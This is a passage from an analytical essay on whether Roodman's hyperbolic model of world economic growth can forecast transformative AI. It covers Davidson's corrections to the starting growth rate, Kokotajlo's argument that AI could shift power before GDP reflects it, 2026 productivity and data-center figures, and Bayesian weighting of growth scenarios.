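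The post advises against using these numbers as a forecast. The predicted singularity has kept moving later as new data have come in. The post suggests a much later median and a much wider range, since a period of unusually fast growth could still begin at any time.

### If only AI could do it

If nothing except AI could cause explosive growth, then explosive growth by 2043 can't be more likely than transformative AI by 2043. Anyone who accepts the curve's 50% chance of explosive growth by 2043 must therefore give transformative AI by then at least a 50% chance.

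But someone could also reason from AI to growth. If they have studied AI research and give transformative AI a 20% chance by 2043, they should give explosive growth at most slightly more than 20% by that date, to allow for other causes, and conclude that the curve's 50% is too high. The premise that only AI could cause explosive growth links the two forecasts, but it is not a reason to trust the curve more than the evidence about AI.

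One reason to trust a projected explosion date less is that faster growth would be an effect of better AI, as the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo points out in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. He compares forecasting AI from GDP to forecasting fossil fuel consumption by extrapolating the world's average temperature. Temperature and fuel consumption are connected, but power stations would be a better starting point for forecasting how much coal people will burn.

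### The curve starts from the wrong growth rate

Roodman's model calculates growth from the size of the economy alone, so its median growth rate for 2020 is about 7%. World output had been growing at about 3.5% a year, and frontier economies at about 2%.

Davidson explains that the error matters so much because, in doublings of the growth rate, the model places the economy already halfway between frontier growth of 2% and the 24% that would define transformative AI. The rate has to double about 1.8 times to get from 2% to 7%, and about 1.8 times more to get from 7% to 24%.

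It has also skipped the slower part of the acceleration. In a hyperbolic economy, the growth rate takes 1/(2 · B · g) years to double, where g is the growth rate at the start. With Roodman's B of 0.552, growth takes 45 years to rise from 2% to 4%, but only six and a half to rise from 14% to 28%. Rising from 2% to 30% takes about 85 years, and 65 of those pass before growth reaches 7%.

To correct this, Davidson started the model from growth rates closer to the real ones. A simple formula reproduces most of the resulting shift in the projected date. The time until infinite output is 1/(B · g), and growth passes 30% about six years before that.

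| Growth in 2020 | Infinite output, by formula | 30% growth, by formula | 30% growth, Davidson's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (original model) | 2046 | 2040 | 2043 |
| 3.5% (world) | 2072 | 2066 | about 2075 |
| 2% (frontier) | 2111 | 2105 | 2110 to 2140 |

The formula leaves out random shocks, and its dates are a few years earlier than Davidson's. His range in the last row comes from two methods. Multiplying growth at every step by 2/7 gives 2110, and a more complicated adjustment gives 2120 to 2140, depending on a timescale he had to choose arbitrarily.

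If we repeat the calculation for 2026 using the International Monetary Fund's forecast of 3.1% world growth, growth reaches 30% in 2078 and output becomes infinite in 2084. With B at 0.43, the value Roodman obtained from annual data after 1950, output becomes infinite in 2101 instead.

Davidson doesn't claim that these adjustments improve the model. If the last few decades have been unusually slow, starting from their growth rate makes the forecast too pessimistic. Roodman's equation treats a slow decade as bad luck, which leaves the economy smaller but doesn't reduce the growth expected from an economy of that size. The adjusted versions assume the shortfall will last. It has already lasted for decades, so that seems the better assumption for the near future, and Davidson gives the adjusted versions more weight over that period.

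### The curve assumes that the feedback loop is running

Davidson also raises a deeper problem, which correcting the starting point doesn't solve. Roodman's parameters measure how strong the ideas feedback loop was over thousands of years, before the demographic transition broke it. Advanced AI might restart the loop, but we can't use a model that assumes the loop is already running to predict when that will happen.

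Suppose growth stays at 3% a year until AI restarts the loop in 2045. If growth then rises from 3% along Roodman's original curve, it reaches 30% after 54 years, in 2099. If it instead jumps to the rate that curve gives for the economy's size in 2045, about 11%, it reaches 30% around 2056. Both dates depend on the 2045 restart, which is an assumption from outside the model, and they would change if the restart came in 2035 or 2080.

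There is a reason to consider the jump. Davidson thinks the unadjusted model is more informative about how fast the world could grow if its population were as large as the economy could support. Today's population is far below that level, because people have used extra output to become richer. If companies could build AI workers until another one no longer paid for itself, the effective workforce might quickly become as large as the economy could support.

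But even the time from restart to 30% growth is doubtful, because the new loop would depend on chips, electricity and better software rather than parents, food and farmland. The historical parameters also reflect changes that won't recur in the same form, such as the spread of education and the growth of research as a profession. Davidson thinks the resemblance between the loops is a reason to expect growth to accelerate again, but that their differences could make the acceleration much faster or slower.

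Roodman's equation doesn't mention population, and Davidson accepts that economic models can technically produce hyperbolic growth even with a constant number of people. But they need more extreme parameter values to do so, and such values are hard to reconcile with a century in which frontier growth didn't accelerate.

### AI could matter before GDP shows it

Kokotajlo's main objection would apply even if someone could predict GWP perfectly. People who want to reduce the risks from AI need to know how long they have before a "point of no return", after which they lose most of their ability to influence the outcome. That point could come years before or after growth accelerates.

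Advances in AI would cause both events, but they might be different advances, with different delays. Accelerating the world economy requires automating many jobs, so AI has to be cheaper than the people who do them. It also requires designing products, building factories and competing with established firms. Gaining political power might require only one very capable system, which a political faction could afford to run even at a million dollars a day. Governments might also keep their best AI for themselves, so it never reached the wider economy.

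His historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. World growth didn't really take off until about 1850, so anyone watching GWP for signs of a shift in power would have noticed it much too late.

Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy, and his scenarios show only that the order of events is uncertain. He also describes a case where growth is gradual even though AI is already as capable as a person. If such a system cost $10,000 per hour of thinking to run, it might be worth using for military strategy or scientific research, but not for bookkeeping. The economy would change slowly until the price fell.

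He therefore rejects two inferences that sceptics draw from slow growth. One is that transformative AI is very unlikely. The other is that it must be at least five years away, because AI would otherwise be raising world output already. Both assume a short delay between AI becoming capable and output rising.

GDP can also understate large improvements because it values goods at roughly current prices. Suppose people spend 1% of their income on legal advice, AI cuts its price by 99%, and they then use ten times as much. Their spending on it falls by 90%. At the original prices, the extra advice would be worth 9% of GDP. But statisticians keep updating the prices as they fall, so the extra advice adds only about 0.9% to GDP. If the displaced lawyers find other work that pays as well as their old jobs, that work adds about another 0.9%.

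Correcting for the value that GDP misses wouldn't fix Roodman's forecast, because GDP also missed value from older inventions. Davidson also has the impression that people don't value free services such as email and social media enough for a correction to bring recent growth back up to the curve. But AI could do a great deal that people find useful without adding much to GDP.

### Capability and growth in 2026

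In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. AI agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Few people would have expected machines to do these things while world growth was still ordinary.

Yet the World Bank's June forecast for world growth in 2026 was 2.5%, which Lichtenberg describes as the weakest pace outside a recession in nearly 20 years. War in the Middle East had raised the price of oil by about a third. In the World Bank's severe scenario, in which energy disruption continues and financial markets come under stress, growth falls to 1.3%. That drop of more than a percentage point would be enough to hide any early effect of AI. AI is also concentrated in a few countries. Developing economies have less than a quarter of the world's data-center capacity, and the 24 poorest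 countries have less than 0.1%.

The United States should show an effect earlier because it has a large AI industry. Its labor productivity rose by about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. But *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the think tank CSIS, compares this with a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure of technology that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. That measure grew by only 0.07%. One year of such data is noisy, but it shows no sign of a takeoff.

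Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, similarly find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far. They think the recent improvement in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. AI use is growing rapidly, but most firms still use it lightly or not at all.

Data center construction is easier to see in the statistics, but its effect on GDP is smaller than it first appears. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that, leaving out investment in information-processing technology, the US economy grew at an annual rate of only 0.1% in early 2025. This figure could be misread as showing that AI was responsible for nearly all American growth.

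A year later, Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that GDP would have been only about 0.3% lower without the data centers (*The AI Boom's Two Engines*, 2026). Americans import most of the equipment, and imports don't count toward GDP. Extra demand also pushes up interest rates, which discourages other investment, such as housing. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) likewise find that the boom contributed less to growth in 2025 than the size of the investment suggests, once they subtract imported hardware.

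Adding the rise in share prices that came with the boom brings Furman's estimate to 0.6%. These figures are effects on the level of GDP, not additions to growth every year. They also measure spending on AI, whereas the feedback loop depends on what AI produces. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large" and leaves any productivity gain out of the estimate.

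So in 2026 AI has remarkable capabilities while economic growth remains ordinary. Kokotajlo's argument allows for this, but we would also see it if AI were very good at mathematics and programming and would never do most of the work in the economy.

Growth figures might give only a few years' warning of transformative AI. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano imagines an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. Suppose it doubles every 18 months while everything else grows by 2.5% a year. When the automated part makes up 1% of output, total growth is 3.1%, which would not seem unusual. Five and a half years later it makes up 10%, and growth is 8%. After another five years it makes up half, and growth is 31%. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because it assumes that the automated part never slows down, even at half the economy.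 But it shows that 3% growth in 2026 is compatible with 30% growth in 2037.

### Using the trend as a prior

The growth record may still help someone decide what to believe before they look at AI. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy describes what he calls the "ignorance story": growth has risen a great deal in the past and we don't fully understand why, so we shouldn't rule out another rise. Christiano's "maybe, maybe not" view is much the same, and he says it leads him to mostly dismiss the argument that this can't be the most important century because most centuries aren't.

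Garfinkel is wary of even this modest use. For almost anything whose growth rate has recently risen sharply, the simplest equation that fits is often hyperbolic. He suspects that extrapolating such equations usually gives bad predictions, because in most cases the growth rate changed once and did not keep rising.

We can put numbers on these attitudes by mixing three forecasts. The first is Roodman's original model, starting from 2019, which taken at face value gives roughly an 85% chance of 30% growth by 2050 and near certainty by 2100. The second slows that model down so that its median is 2075, to match Davidson's adjustment for 3.5% growth, and gives chances of about 1% and 95% by those dates. In the third, growth never accelerates again. The table shows the result for three sets of weights.

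| Original model | Adjusted model | No acceleration | 30% growth by 2050 | 30% growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 43% | 79% |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 9% | 39% |
| 1% | 9% | 90% | 1% | 10% |

The result for 2100 is essentially the combined weight on the two accelerating models, and the result for 2050 depends almost entirely on the weight given to the original model. The choice of adjustment also matters. If the adjusted model started from frontier growth of 2%, its median would be 2110 or later, and the 39% in the middle row would fall below 25%.

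Recent data can help set some of these weights. The original model implies growth of at least 7% in 2026, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. A steady-growth model might predict 3.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, as in the 2001–2019 data. Actual growth of 3.1% would be about seven times as probable under steady growth, so someone who started with equal confidence in the two models would end the year with about 12% confidence in the original one. Much of that drop comes from the wide spread of the original model's predictions, which may reflect its exaggerated randomness more than its acceleration. But narrowing the spread to 1.4 points raises the ratio in favor of steady growth to nearly 50.

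Growth data would take much longer to distinguish the adjusted model from steady growth. On the adjusted curve, growth would rise from 3.1% in 2026 to only 3.7% in 2036 and 4.7% in 2046. For at least a decade, the difference from steady growth would be smaller than normal year-to-year variation. How much weight to give the adjusted model depends mainly on whether one expects something to restart the feedback loop, and AI is the main candidate.

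Even a small probability of explosive growth can matter. Roodman observes that adding a tiny chance of his explosive model to a conventional forecast makes the expected value of future output infinite. That result depends on taking the infinity literally, but a large finite increase has a similar, milder effect. Suppose there is a 99% chance that output grows by 2.5% a year until 2100, which makes it about six times as large, and a 1% chance that it becomes 1,000 times as large. The median forecast is still about six times current output, but the average is about 16 times. Someone planning for extreme outcomes should care about that 1%, though the average depends heavily on the figure of 1,000, which I chose only for illustration.

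Evidence about AI can then change the forecast substantially. If the evidence is 20 times as likely when explosive growth is coming this century as when it isn't, a prior of 39% rises to 93% and a prior of 10% rises to 69%. If it is only three times as likely, they rise to 66% and 25%, so the choice of prior still matters a great deal. Anyone who does this calculation has to choose the prior without using what they know about AI, or they will count the same evidence twice.
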